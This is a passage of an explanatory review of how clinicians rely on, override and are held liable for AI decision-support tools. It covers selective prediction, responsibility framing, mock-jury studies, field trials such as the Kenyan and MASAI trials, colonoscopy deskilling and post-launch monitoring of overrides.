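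A list that clinicians can override is a reasonable compromise if the hospital records the results of the overrides. The hospital could count how often clinicians override the list to choose a correct answer it left out, and how often they reject a correct answer that was on it. If the second number is much larger, clinicians may need to see how often the list actually includes the correct answer.

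### Hiding unreliable predictions

Selective prediction withholds some of the AI's advice but does not limit the clinician's options. Researchers have often estimated its benefits by simulation. They take clinicians' unaided answers, replace them with AI-assisted ones where the AI is reliable, and calculate the overall accuracy. This assumes that clinicians who know the AI has withheld its advice will decide as they would without AI. The proposal to divide cases between radiologists and an AI, described earlier, relies on a similar assumption.

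Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues tested the assumption with 259 American clinicians in *On the Limits of Selective AI Prediction* (2025). Each clinician read the records of nine real patients hospitalised with acute respiratory failure, including a chest X-ray and laboratory results. For each patient, they judged separately whether pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD) were contributing, and then chose treatments.

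Clinicians had no AI for the first three patients. For the other six, the researchers randomly assigned each clinician to one of two versions of the same tool. One showed a score for each of the three conditions. The other replaced unreliable scores with the message "the model defers to you" but still showed the rest. Clinicians given the second version had to pass a short check that they understood the message.

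The researchers picked the unreliable scores by hand. Out of 135 scores for 45 patients, they chose 28 that were right only about 10% of the time on average. On these 28 judgements, the results were:

| | No AI | Wrong AI shown | AI hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 66% | 56% | 64% |
| False alarms, when the condition was absent | 27% | 43% | 21% |
| Misses, when the condition was present | 39% | 44% | 46% |

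Hiding the scores recovered most of the accuracy that clinicians lost to wrong advice, but they missed more cases and raised fewer false alarms than clinicians without AI. In 100 such judgements, half of them on patients with the condition, clinicians without AI would make about 14 false alarms and 20 misses. With the scores hidden, they would make about 11 false alarms and 23 misses. The total number of errors is about the same, but missing a pneumonia is usually worse than prescribing unnecessary antibiotics.

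The rise in missed diagnoses could be due to chance. The rise in missed treatments was larger, about 35% in relative terms, and statistically significant. The comparison with no AI is weaker than the randomised comparison between the two versions of the tool, because every clinician worked without AI first and may have been more tired or more practised later. In the randomised comparison, hiding the wrong scores halved the false alarms and made almost no difference to the misses. A hospital that already shows every score therefore has good reason to consider hiding the unreliable ones. If a hospital with no AI introduces the tool, its misses may rise even with those scores hidden.

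Jabbour and colleagues suggest several reasons for the misses. Clinicians may have read the message as a sign that the condition was absent, despite the check. The remaining scores may also have drawn their attention to the other two conditions. If the tool shows a high score for heart failure and nothing for pneumonia, heart failure comes to mind more easily. Finally, clinicians rated these cases slightly more difficult and may have reasoned about them differently. The experiment could not separate these explanations.

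Hiding the scores seemed to help clinicians with less medical training most. Wrong scores lowered accuracy by 21 percentage points among physician assistants and nurse practitioners, compared with 6 points among physicians. Hiding the scores raised accuracy again by 15 points in the first group and 4 in the second. The study had too few participants to test these differences statistically.

A real tool would choose which scores to hide less accurately than Jabbour and colleagues did, because they already knew which scores were wrong. Software has to estimate this, usually from its confidence in each score. It would still show some wrong scores with high confidence, and any right score it hid might have led a clinician to correct a mistake. Before switching on selective prediction, a hospital can run it on past cases and count how many right and wrong scores it would have hidden.

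Hiding all three scores whenever one is unreliable would avoid drawing attention to the remaining conditions. But the 23 patients with unreliable scores had 41 reliable scores as well as the 28 unreliable ones, and the tool would hide those too. Scores of that kind were right about 91% of the time. Alternatively, the tool could ask for the clinician's own judgement on the hidden condition before showing the other scores, so that she considers pneumonia, for example, before she sees the score for heart failure. This would take extra time only when the tool withholds a score, but no one has tested it.

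## Assigning responsibility for the decision

The emergency doctor signs the report on the breathless man's X-ray, so she is responsible for it, whatever the software showed or left out. This benefits the companies that sell decision support. *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* (Bettelheim, 2026) describes a wrongful-death case in Alabama in which the developer of a tool that screened for heart abnormalities escaped liability because its licence left final medical decisions to doctors. Hospitals, courts and lawmakers could divide responsibility differently, and their choice can change what the doctor decides.

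### Telling physicians who answers for the diagnosis

In *Impact of Responsibility Allocation Structures on Diagnostic Quality in AI-Assisted Diagnosis*, Liu and Wu randomly assigned 105 licensed physicians to four groups and analysed the 96 who passed attention checks, 24 in each group. For each of ten written cases adapted from the Chinese medical licensing examination, the physicians gave a diagnosis, rated their confidence, and then saw a diagnosis and reasoning from GPT-5.2. They could revise their diagnosis only if it differed from GPT-5.2's.

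Three of the groups first read a statement about how responsibility is divided between physicians and the AI's developers, then saw prompts about it during the cases. One statement gave the physician full responsibility, and another split it equally between the physician and the developers. Under the third arrangement, which Liu and Wu call dynamic, reminders of responsibility appeared when the physician and the AI disagreed. The control group received no statement about responsibility.

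| Responsibility | Final accuracy | Gap between confidence and accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Control | 59% | 15 points |
| Full | 60% | 19 points |
| Equal | 50% | 38 points |
| Dynamic | 72% | 4 points |

Physicians revised their diagnoses more often under equal and dynamic responsibility than in the other two groups. They revised about equally often under both, but compared with the control group, their accuracy was clearly higher under dynamic responsibility and probably lower under equal responsibility (p = 0.07).

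Liu and Wu suggest that people who share responsibility equally may leave some of the thinking to the AI, but they did not measure how responsible anyone felt. They also don't report separate results for right and wrong advice, so we can't tell whether equal responsibility led physicians to accept more of the AI's mistakes. The 4-point gap between confidence and score looks implausibly small. With only ten cases, even a well-calibrated physician's confidence would usually differ from her score by more than that by chance.

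The dynamic arrangement may have succeeded mainly because it interrupted physicians at the moment of disagreement, a form of cognitive forcing, rather than because of how it assigned responsibility. A prompt to "check the case again" might have worked as well. Physicians in this group also took less of the credit for the diagnoses, so the arrangement that made them most accurate may not be the one that makes a decision feel most like their own.

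Telling physicians that they were fully responsible for the decision made no clear difference, though an effect of up to about 10 points in either direction remains possible. Licensed physicians probably assume they are responsible anyway, so telling them adds little. Mosier and colleagues also found no clear effect of making pilots accountable.

### How mock jurors judge a radiologist who disagrees

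A statement on a screen has no legal force, whereas a lawsuit can cost a doctor a great deal. Michael Bernstein, Grayson Baird and colleagues studied this with 1,334 members of the public in an experiment published in *NEJM AI* in 2025. Each person read about a radiologist who had missed either a brain bleed or a lung cancer, and judged whether the radiologist had met the duty of care. The accounts differed in what an AI had found and what jurors learned about its error rate. AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* gives the percentages who sided with the patient:

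| What jurors read | Brain bleed | Lung cancer |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| AI also missed it | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| AI also missed it, and 1% of its all-clears are wrong | 34.0% | 56.4% |
| AI found it | 72.9% | 78.7% |
| AI found it, and 50% of its flags are false | 48.8% | 73.1% |

A radiologist who disagreed with a correct AI flag fared worse than one who had no AI, by 17 percentage points in the brain-bleed case and 14 in the lung-cancer case. When the AI also missed the abnormality, the radiologist was not clearly better off than with no AI. Information about the AI's errors helped the radiologist in every comparison, but less in the cancer case.

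In Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025), Bernstein attributes jurors' strictness to a belief that AI is "magic and gets everything perfect". That would explain why the error rates mattered, but jurors also had a sensible reason to be stricter, because a radiologist who has been warned has a better chance of finding the bleed. The warning is weaker if half of all flags are false, so jurors who considered the error rate were not necessarily correcting a prejudice.

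In March 2026 the same group reported in *Nature Health* that the workflow also affects how people judge the radiologist. They gave 282 people the brain-bleed case, in which the AI flagged the scan and the radiologist saw no bleed. According to Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*, nearly 75% found that the radiologist had failed in the duty of care if the radiologist read the scan once, with the flag already present, compared with 53% if the radiologist read it once before the flag and again afterwards. The 53% is close to the 56% for a radiologist without AI in the earlier experiment, so the second reading may remove most of the added blame for missing a bleed that the AI flagged.

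This gives hospitals a legal reason to choose the human-first workflow that the second radiologist used. But the experiments on timing found no clear gain in accuracy from human-first reading, which usually takes longer. A hospital could therefore spend the extra time to look careful in court without making patients any safer. AJMC (2026) adds that nobody knows whether a second reading would reduce liability when the AI misses the abnormality too.

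### Disagreement over treatment

Legal scholars once expected malpractice law to discourage doctors from using AI, because following an unusual recommendation would mean departing from standard care. *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) tested this expectation on 2,000 American adults. *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment and added German participants, because German courts rely heavily on court-appointed medical experts.

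Participants read about a woman with ovarian cancer whose doctor consulted the hospital's AI about her chemotherapy dose. The AI recommended either the standard dose or a different one, the doctor accepted or rejected the advice, and the patient came to harm in every version. Participants then rated how reasonable the doctor's decision was, from 1 to 7.

| Dose given | AI's advice | 1,202 American adults | 248 German physicians | 1,358 German adults |
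|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Same dose | 5.5 | 6.0 | 5.2 |
| Standard | Different dose | 5.0 | 5.8 | 4.9 |
| Non-standard | Same dose | 5.2 | 6.1 | 4.8 |
| Non-standard | Different dose | 4.7 | 5.3 | 4.7 |

All three groups judged a doctor less harshly for accepting standard advice than for rejecting it. When the AI recommended the non-standard dose, whether the doctor accepted or rejected it made little difference to their judgments. Tacconelli and colleagues conclude that doctors have a strong incentive to follow standard advice and more freedom when the advice is non-standard.

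Comparing doctors who accept standard advice with doctors who reject it mixes two effects, because those who reject it also give non-standard treatment. Comparing doctors who gave the same dose separates these effects. Americans rated a doctor about 0.4 points higher when the AI agreed with the dose, whichever dose the doctor chose. This was slightly more than the 0.3 points for giving standard care. German physicians rated a doctor who used the non-standard dose about 0.8 points higher if the AI had recommended it. An AI recommendation can therefore serve as an excuse for unusual treatment, even to physicians like those who might advise a German court.

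### When agreeing is prudent for the doctor

The legal risk gives a doctor a reason to act on a flag that she believes is false. Suppose the software flags a possible brain bleed on 100 scans that she considers clear, and two of the patients do have a bleed. If she overrules every flag, she harms two patients and spares 98 an unnecessary test. If both patients sue, jurors like those in the first experiment will return about 1.5 verdicts against her on average, compared with 1.1 if no AI had been involved. If she orders follow-up for all 100, she misses neither bleed and avoids both lawsuits, and the 98 patients who have an unnecessary test won't take her to court.

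Baird describes the same incentive. A radiologist who disagrees with the AI and turns out to be wrong can expect that "this will be used against you", so patients undergo extra tests and everyone pays for them. The extra testing may be acceptable when it is a quick repeat scan, but follow-up for a suspected lung cancer can mean a biopsy, which may collapse a lung.

Doctors are under pressure to act on the AI's flags, but not to agree with it in general. If the AI marks nothing and the doctor suspects a bleed, ordering another scan carries little legal risk, and deferring to the AI does not clearly protect her if that turns out to be wrong. But when jurors learned that the AI's all-clears are nearly always right, only 34% sided with the patient in the brain-bleed case. Publishing error rates could therefore make it legally safer to overrule a false flag, but also to accept a false all-clear.

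These studies measured the opinions of people who read short accounts without hearing lawyers or witnesses or deliberating as a jury, and most real malpractice cases settle out of court. The studies did not observe whether radiologists change their readings to avoid lawsuits. If they do, doctors in practice may accept more false flags than the over-reliance rates in earlier sections suggest, because those rates come mostly from experiments in which nobody could sue the participants.

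Changing the law could weaken the incentive. *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026) cites Johns Hopkins researchers who found that people consistently hold physicians more liable than AI vendors, health systems or regulators. *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients* (Bruce, 2026) describes a framework from October 2026 in which the American Medical Association (AMA), the largest American physicians' group, splits responsibility among physicians, developers and health systems. In November the AMA called for laws to protect physicians who use an AI product as intended, and to hold hospitals or insurers responsible for harm when they require a particular product.

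Lawmakers would have to decide whether "as intended" covers a doctor who overrules the product. If the protection applied only to doctors who followed the advice, overruling it would become relatively riskier than it is now. No-fault compensation, which Holm and colleagues favour, avoids that problem because patients would not have to prove that the doctor was at fault.

### Three rules for a disagreement

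A hospital could also tell clinicians what to do when they and the AI disagree. *The Ethics and Epistemology of Clinician-AI Disagreement in Medicine* (Pozzi, Sand and Jongsma, 2026) compares three proposals using an invented case. A 75-year-old arrives at the emergency department short of breath, and a CT scan shows a small clot in a minor artery of the lung. The patient has bled from the gut before and is worried about taking blood thinners. An AI that generally performs as well as clinicians recommends a full dose, but the doctor prefers to give none and monitor the patient closely.

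Under the first rule, the clinician defers to the AI if it is more accurate. This gives the most correct answers if the two differ only in accuracy. The main objection is that they may have different evidence. The clinician has heard the patient's worries and seen that the patient is stable, and the AI's average accuracy doesn't show what it would have recommended given those facts. Pozzi and colleagues also argue that claims of AI outperforming doctors are often inflated. That argument is weaker now because the AI alone was more accurate than the clinicians in several experiments described earlier, but even a more accurate AI can lack a fact that would change the decision.

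The second rule lets the clinician overrule the AI. Pozzi and colleagues find versions of it in guidance from the AMA and the World Health Organization, and in the EU's AI Act, which requires that human overseers can "disregard, override or reverse" the output of a high-risk system. The rule keeps a responsible person in charge, but these texts don't specify when overruling is justified. The rule also lets clinicians reject good advice. The radiologists reading prostate scans, for example, were wrong more often than right when they overruled the AI.

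Under the third rule, which Kempt and Nagel proposed in 2022, a second physician reviews every case in which the doctor and the AI disagree on the diagnosis. Two doctors can question each other's reasons and share responsibility in a way that a doctor and an AI cannot. But the second review causes delay, which is dangerous for a patient with a clot and expensive in other cases. In the earlier example of 100 chest films, the doctor and the AI initially disagreed on 34, so a colleague would have to read those 34 but would not see the eight that both had got wrong.

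Pozzi and colleagues reject any standard rule and recommend treating a disagreement with the AI as information. The doctor might repeat a test or compromise on a short course of blood thinners. The sepsis experiment suggested that physicians sometimes do well by adapting advice. But a compromise can be worse than either original plan, and some questions, such as whether a film shows a pneumothorax, don't allow one.

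A hospital could instead base its response to a disagreement between doctor and AI on the cause of the disagreement. If the doctor knows something relevant that the AI was not given, she has good reason to overrule it. If both have judged the same shadow on an image, the judgment of whichever has been more accurate on such shadows should count for more. In that case, a second opinion is most useful when the two have been similarly accurate, the stakes are high and the patient can wait.

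### What physicians fear losing

Physicians may worry less about losing the right to decide than about pressure over how they use it. *Investigating the Potential Effects of Medical AI Systems on Physician Autonomy* (Grosser, 2026) reports interviews with seven German hospital physicians who had used an AI tool for choosing antibiotics in sepsis. Most did not expect to lose clinical autonomy. All thought physicians should remain the main decision-makers, some because physicians are legally accountable.

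Their fears were more specific. Some expected colleagues to lose skills or "stop reasoning for themselves". Some thought savings from AI could turn into pressure to cut costs, and one imagined health insurers urging hospitals to listen to the AI. A few said disagreeing with the AI would make them doubt their own competence, while others said it would not. The seven interviews, with a median length of 21 minutes, were mainly meant to test the questions and are too few to show how common these views are.

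Less experienced people may feel more threatened by AI. *AI Perceptions, Professional Identity, and AI-Supported Clinical Decisions Among Medical Students* (Moldt, Festl-Wietek et al., 2026) describes a German survey of 93 students and 65 clinicians, in which the students reported a greater threat to their professional identity. A junior doctor who doubts herself may find it especially hard to overrule an AI if she must justify doing so in writing.

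### Logs and written reasons

A log should contain the advice exactly as the doctor saw it, the software version, her final answer and, in a human-first workflow, her first answer. Without all of these, a hospital can't tell whether the AI corrected or misled her. The same log can become evidence in a lawsuit. *Radiologist burnout* describes institutions that store AI findings permanently with the images, which adds to radiologists' stress because false flags stay on the record too.

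The mock-jury results suggest that hospitals should store the tool's measured error rates with each flag. A stored flag is evidence against a radiologist who overruled it, and the error rates would let the radiologist show how often such flags were false at the time.

Many designers would require clinicians to write a reason for each override, because they think a clinician should have to justify departing from an accurate system. In the example of 100 films, the doctor's final answer differed from the AI's on 19. If each reason took 30 seconds to write, she would spend nearly ten minutes on them, which she could avoid by agreeing with the AI every time.

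The requirement would also miss 12 of her 23 errors, because in those she agreed with wrong advice; the other 11 were overrides. Pozzi and colleagues similarly object to demanding justification only for disagreement, since nobody knows beforehand whether the clinician or the AI is right. Still, 58% of her overrides were wrong, compared with 15% of her agreements, so a hospital has good reason to check a larger share of the overrides.

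| Written reason required for | What it encourages |
|---|---|
| Overrides only | Accepting advice she doubts, including false flags |
| Agreements only | Rejecting advice she would otherwise have accepted |
| Every case | Stock phrases, at a cost of 50 minutes per 100 films |
| A random sample of both | Thinking about either choice, since she may have to explain it |

None of the experiments above compared these policies. In the experiment by Liu and Wu, physicians had to reconsider only when they disagreed with the AI, and the dynamic group still became more accurate. That rule may help when the AI is usually right, but it doesn't prompt physicians to reconsider when they and the AI agree on a wrong answer. For a sample of cases, the software could prompt physicians to enter the evidence for their final answer before it shows whether the case counts as an agreement or an override, so that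 both take the same work.

If managers or insurers use the log to compare doctors by their number of overrides, doctors can improve their figures by agreeing with the AI more often. Some of the physicians in Grosser's study feared this kind of cost pressure. A fairer comparison would use later scans or expert review to find how many of each doctor's overrides and agreements were right, with enough cases of both to tell skill from luck.

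## Testing the tool in clinical practice

Checking whether a clinician was right to override the tool requires a later scan or an expert's review, and most hospital cases get neither. Ordinary clinical work differs from the experiments described so far in other ways too.

Both the disease and the AI's errors are rarer in clinical practice than in laboratory studies. The pneumothorax software in the earlier example misses one case in every 1,000 films. A doctor who reads 100 films a day will encounter a miss about once every ten working days, whereas a laboratory study might show her several in an afternoon. Rare errors do less harm in total, but she may be more likely to accept each one because she has stopped expecting them. To test this, researchers would have to follow her through about 1,000 films to see how she responds to a single miss.

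Real collections of scans are just as unbalanced. In *Retrospective comparison of three commercial artificial intelligence algorithms*, only 176 of 3,902 emergency head scans showed a bleed. Two radiologists and three AI products all read 3,517 of the scans as clear. The researchers determined whether there was a bleed only for the other 385, so a bleed that all five missed would have been counted as a clear scan.

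Cases also overlap and pass between clinicians. In a trial in Kenyan clinics, more than one clinician handled 306 of the visits, partly because of shift changes, which makes it hard to tell whose decision the AI influenced. Outcomes also often don't show whether a diagnosis was right. A patient with a viral infection recovers even if the doctor wrongly diagnosed bacterial pneumonia, so nobody learns of the mistake.

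Four recent trials come closer to practice than most of the earlier experiments, but only the Kenyan and Swedish ones affected patients' care.

| Trial | Main result | Reliance | Sense of agency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kenyan primary care, 9,691 patients | Treatment failed in 2.2% with the tool and 2.0% without | Measured on 1,000 alerts | No scale used |
| Rheumatology, 82 physicians | 33.3% of diagnoses right with the tool and 35.0% without | Exploratory measure | Not reported |
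| Four chest X-ray products, 1,200 patients | No overall gain in accuracy | Not reported | Not reported |
| Swedish mammography, about 106,000 women | Screening detected 80.5% of cancers with AI and 73.8% without | Not reported | Not reported |

### The Kenyan trial

In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 clinics to work with or without a tool called AI Consult. Clinical officers hold a three-year diploma and deliver much of Kenya's primary care. The tool used GPT-4o, now an old model, to check what clinicians entered in patients' records, then showed a green, yellow or red signal, with red for critical concerns. Clinicians could ignore any signal.

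Treatment failure meant that within 14 days the patient returned with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned care elsewhere or came to harm. Failure was slightly more common with the tool, but after adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool (odds ratio 0.77, 95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08). The adjustment probably reversed the result because the two groups drew patients from the clinics in different proportions. One clinic contributed 329 patients with the tool and 24 without it, while another contributed 90 with it and 585 without it.

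The adjusted result is equivalent to about five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with a plausible range from 13 fewer to one more. Agweyu and colleagues had planned the trial to detect a halving of failures, so it could easily miss a smaller benefit. Hospitalisation and death are even rarer than these failures. Detecting a modest effect on them could require more than 100,000 patients, according to NIHR Birmingham Biomedical Research Centre's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* (2026).

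The evidence for better decisions comes from experts who reviewed the records of 2,000 visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool. The odds of an appropriate diagnosis were 74% higher with the tool, and the odds of an appropriate treatment plan were 71% higher. However, clinicians could copy the tool's suggestions into their notes, so the experts may partly have been grading the AI's text. Agweyu and colleagues found no clear difference in specific actions, such as prescribing the correct antibiotic or starting treatment for high blood pressure.

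The experts also reviewed 1,000 red alerts and judged the AI's advice mostly or definitely appropriate in 918. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The experts rated only 82 pieces of advice below "mostly appropriate", so clinicians completely rejected advice the experts considered appropriate in at least 150 cases. Under-reliance was therefore common, and the experts considered the clinician's response justified in only 28.4% of cases.

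These figures provide little evidence about over-reliance, because a red alert appears when the AI's assessment conflicts with something the clinician has written. Over-reliance is more dangerous when the AI gives a green signal to a wrong plan, and Agweyu and colleagues reported no such review of green signals.

The evidence on agency is weaker than the publicity suggests. The rules let clinicians ignore the tool's advice, but the trial did not measure whether they felt free to do so. NIHR Birmingham Biomedical Research Centre quotes Alastair Denniston, a co-author, as saying that AI can work in real clinics "without undermining patient trust or clinician autonomy". An earlier study of the tool, *AI-based Clinical Decision Support* (2025), describes preserving autonomy as a design aim.

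The claim seems to rest on interviews with staff at the same clinics, which Obong'o, Njenga and colleagues (2026) report in *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns*. One clinician told them that the tool "doesn't limit your thinking or thought process". However, they studied an earlier version that gave advice only when a clinician pressed a button, whereas the version in the trial checked the record automatically. Clinicians rated only 31% of the earlier version's responses, and gave a thumbs-up to 99.5% of those they rated. Obong'o and colleagues did not study whether clinicians had become dependent on the tool.

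### Faster answers without better ones

The rheumatology trial used written cases, so it was closer to a laboratory experiment than a field trial. MedPage Today's *AI Diagnosing Rheumatic Disease?* (2026) describes how 82 physicians in Germany and Norway, only about a quarter of them rheumatologists, each diagnosed three cases. Half used Prof. Valmed, a language model with European approval for medical use, and half used their normal resources.

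Physicians with the tool took an average of 94 seconds per case, compared with 206 for the others. Their first choice was right in 22% of cases before they consulted the tool and 33% afterwards, which matched the accuracy of the tool alone. Ordinary resources helped the other group about as much but took more than twice as long. The tool group's average confidence rose from 39% to 57%, however, which left them more overconfident than before. The researchers reported substantial over-reliance and little under-reliance, but called this analysis exploratory. The study used only three cases, so all of these figures depend heavily on which diseases the researchers chose.

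EMJ's *AI Speeds Chest X-Ray Reading Without Improving Accuracy* reports a similar pattern in Munich. Five radiologists with one to six years of experience read X-rays from 1,200 consecutive patients five times, once without AI and once with each of four commercial AI products, at least 14 days apart. Because the patients were consecutive, the sample had a realistic mix of healthy and diseased chests.

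None of the products consistently made the radiologists more accurate. With some combinations of radiologist and product, accuracy fell for nodules and for fluid around the lungs because false alarms increased. Three of the five radiologists became faster, by 6 to 17 seconds per case, and four became more confident. The researchers were concerned about automation bias, which would produce extra false alarms. To confirm that it was the cause, they would need to know how many of those false alarms the software had marked first.

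### More cancers found at screening

The Swedish trial, called MASAI, has the strongest evidence of benefit. It compared AI-supported reading with the standard procedure, in which two radiologists read every mammogram. According to Sánchez, screening with AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, and another 1.55 per 1,000 appeared before the next screening round. The share detected at screening was therefore:

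6.4 ÷ (6.4 + 1.55) = 80.5%

With standard reading, the corresponding rates were 5.0 and 1.76 per 1,000. AI also cut the reading workload by 44%, and 98.5% of healthy women were correctly cleared in both groups.

Most of the improvement came from finding 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women at screening. Only about 0.2 fewer per 1,000 appeared between rounds, a difference that could be due to chance. Some of the extra cancers would presumably have been found at the next round, when they might have been harder to treat, and others might never have caused harm. The trial did not measure deaths from breast cancer or overdiagnosis, so its results do not show how many there were of each.

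MASAI tested a whole screening procedure. Since the workload nearly halved, the AI must have changed how much reading radiologists did as well as what they saw on the screen. The results support using this procedure, but they don't show how often radiologists dropped a correct suspicion because the AI disagreed. A hospital that uses the same software differently can't assume the same benefit.

### Performance when the AI is switched off

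Working with a tool may also change how clinicians perform without it. This effect could take months to appear, and researchers who only compare assisted with unassisted work can miss it or even mistake it for a benefit.

The main evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor searches the bowel with a camera for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced AI detection in late 2021 and then used it on some days but not others. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before its introduction with colonoscopies done without AI in the three months after.

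Doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%) before and 145 of 648 (22.4%) after, a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they had 28 years of experience on average.

The study was observational and did not randomly assign doctors to AI exposure. Patients in the second period were younger, which should lower the detection rate, but more of them were men, which should raise it. Detection remained lower after Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for age and sex. They did not know why more than a third of the patients had come for a colonoscopy, so the two groups of patients may have differed in other ways.

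Another possible explanation is that the doctors searched less carefully because they were busier. The same doctors performed 795 eligible colonoscopies in the first period and 1,382 in the second, including those with AI but excluding the first 100 at each centre. It is also unclear how much the fall mattered to patients, because the average number of advanced adenomas found per colonoscopy did not change.

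A doctor who finds fewer adenomas without AI may have lost the ability to spot them, or may still have it but search less hard on days when the usual prompts are missing. Lost ability may require retraining, whereas a doctor who is searching less hard should recover quickly once she notices. In a letter responding to the study, Asaf Levartovsky and Uri Kopylov cite an eye-tracking experiment in which endoscopists' eyes travelled less over the bowel wall when AI was on, which would fit either explanation.

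A more favourable reading is that doctors moved their effort elsewhere. Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) call this "skill reallocation" in a letter also titled *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*. If the AI reliably points out adenomas, a doctor might spend more time exposing hidden folds of the bowel or judging which growths matter. Van de Sande and colleagues consider this harmful only if hospitals let clinicians lose the skills they need when the AI fails. The study did not measure those other skills, so it provides no evidence that they improved.

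Some lost skills may not matter. In Tanner (2026), *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?*, the surgeon Nabil Chehade recalls worrying that colleagues trained in keyhole surgery would not know how to open the abdomen when something went wrong. Surgeons later learned to handle many of those complications without opening it. But this took 15 to 20 years, and if a hospital's AI fails, its doctors need to be able to work without it immediately.

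Loss of skill could also make AI look better in trials. Budzyń and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 20 randomised trials, which found that AI raised adenoma detection by 8.1 percentage points. If the doctors in those trials had also become 6 points worse without AI because they used it on other days, the true gain over doctors who had never used it would be only about 2 points. In a reply to van de Sande and colleagues, Budzyń and two co-authors raise this possibility but call their own study hypothesis-generating. One of the co-authors, Yuichi Mori, told Scientific American that there is "no established solution against deskilling right now".

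### When the record agrees with the tool

Hospitals often judge an AI by comparing its output with clinicians' signed reports. Once clinicians have seen the AI's advice, this comparison becomes partly circular. Take the emergency doctor's 100 films from the section on measuring reliance:

| The hospital compares the AI with | The AI's apparent accuracy |
|---|---|
| The true diagnoses | 80% |
| Her answers before seeing the AI's | 66% |
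| Her final reports | 81% |
| Reports by a doctor who signs whatever the AI suggests | 100% |

The 81% is close to the AI's true accuracy only by coincidence. Her final reports disagree with the AI on 19 films, and the AI was right on 11 of those. Another 12 of the AI's 20 real errors are not counted because she reported the same thing. The more clinicians rely on a tool, the more accurate it looks by this method, and a supplier who retrains the software on such reports trains it to repeat its mistakes.

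Baltay, Ilcsik and Borbély (2026), in *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation*, show how strongly results can depend on the labels used as the correct answers. Fifty-one Hungarian high-school students looked for arthritis in 50 knee X-rays, once with an AI and once without, 28 days apart. The AI was trained on a public collection of labelled X-rays, and the researchers first scored the students against labels from the same collection. By those labels, the AI raised the students' accuracy from 60.4% to 65.3%, a gain unlikely to be due to chance.

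A radiologist and two trainee radiologists then graded the X-rays without seeing the labels or the AI's output. They considered 23 of the 50 too borderline to call. On the other 27, the students' accuracy rose only from 78.4% to 80.8%, which could be due to chance.

Most of the original gain came from the 23 borderline X-rays. On these, seeing the AI's answer turned 116 wrong answers into right ones and 26 right answers into wrong ones, where "right" meant matching the public collection's label. The AI therefore moved students towards that collection's way of labelling doubtful knees, which may or may not be correct.

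Measured over-reliance also halved, from 15.6% of answers to 7.8%, although the students had done nothing differently. Leaving out the borderline X-rays accounted for 4.2 percentage points of the fall, and new labels on the remaining X-rays accounted for the other 3.6.

The new labels are not necessarily better. The three readers often disagreed before they met to discuss the cases, and they may just have been readier to diagnose arthritis than the original labellers. Baltay and colleagues found no sign that the AI shared a particular bias with the public labels. No one used AI to produce the public labels, so the experiment demonstrates the general problem rather than the circular version that arises in hospitals. The Munich study might have had a related problem, because its standard was the final clinical report, with CT results where available. If a product correctly marked a nodule that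 the report had missed, and the patient had no CT scan, the mark would count as a false alarm.

### Monitoring after launch

Before launch, a hospital can run the tool silently, storing its output without showing it to anyone. After a few months, the hospital will know how clinicians perform without the tool and which kinds of cases the tool gets wrong. It should keep these cases, because it can't collect more like them once the tool's advice has started to influence clinicians.

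After launch, five checks cover most of what can go wrong. None is conclusive by itself.

| Check | Sign of trouble | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Blind re-reads | Many errors on cases where clinician and AI agreed | The second reader may make the same mistake |
| Unaided cases | Results fall below the level before launch | Patients may have changed, or clinicians may try less hard |
| Overrides, split by whether they were right | Few overrides and many accepted AI errors | Later tests mostly follow cases that somebody found suspicious |
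| Reading time | Times on unmarked films keep falling while misses rise | Practice also makes people faster |
| Agency questions | Clinicians feel less free to disagree | People can feel in charge and check nothing |

In a blind re-read, a colleague reads a random sample of cases without seeing the AI's marks or the first report. The sample has to include cases where the clinician and the AI agreed, since nobody else will look at those again. It should also include extra high-risk patients, because 100 random films may include only one pneumothorax. In the study of head scans, AI products flagged 24 bleeds that the first radiologist had missed, and the second radiologist found 16 of them. A second reader therefore catches many errors but not all, so later scans or a panel should settle disputed cases.

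Unaided cases show whether clinicians are losing skill. The hospital could switch the AI off on random days, as the Polish centres did, but some patients would then go without a useful tool. A gentler method is to hide the AI's advice on a random sample of cases until the clinician has recorded an answer. Clinicians may still try less hard if they know help is coming, so the hospital could also test them occasionally on stored films with known diagnoses. If scores fall, the hospital can check whether they recover after a few weeks of regular unaided practice. Recovery would suggest lost habits rather than a lasting loss of skill.

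A hospital would need about 820 unaided colonoscopies before launch and 820 after to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the adenoma detection rate from 28.4% to 22.4%. The 19 Polish doctors averaged only 42 each before and 34 after. Such an audit can therefore show a decline across a department, but it can't fairly identify which doctor has declined.

The override rate is the easiest figure to collect and the easiest to misread. Suppose two departments each read 1,000 films and override the AI on 2% of them:

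| | Good tool, attentive doctors | Weaker tool, inattentive doctors |
|---|---|---|
| AI errors | 20 | 100 |
| Overrides | 20 | 20 |
| Overrides that were right | 17 | 10 |
| Overrides that were wrong | 3 | 10 |
| AI errors that doctors accepted | 3 | 90 |

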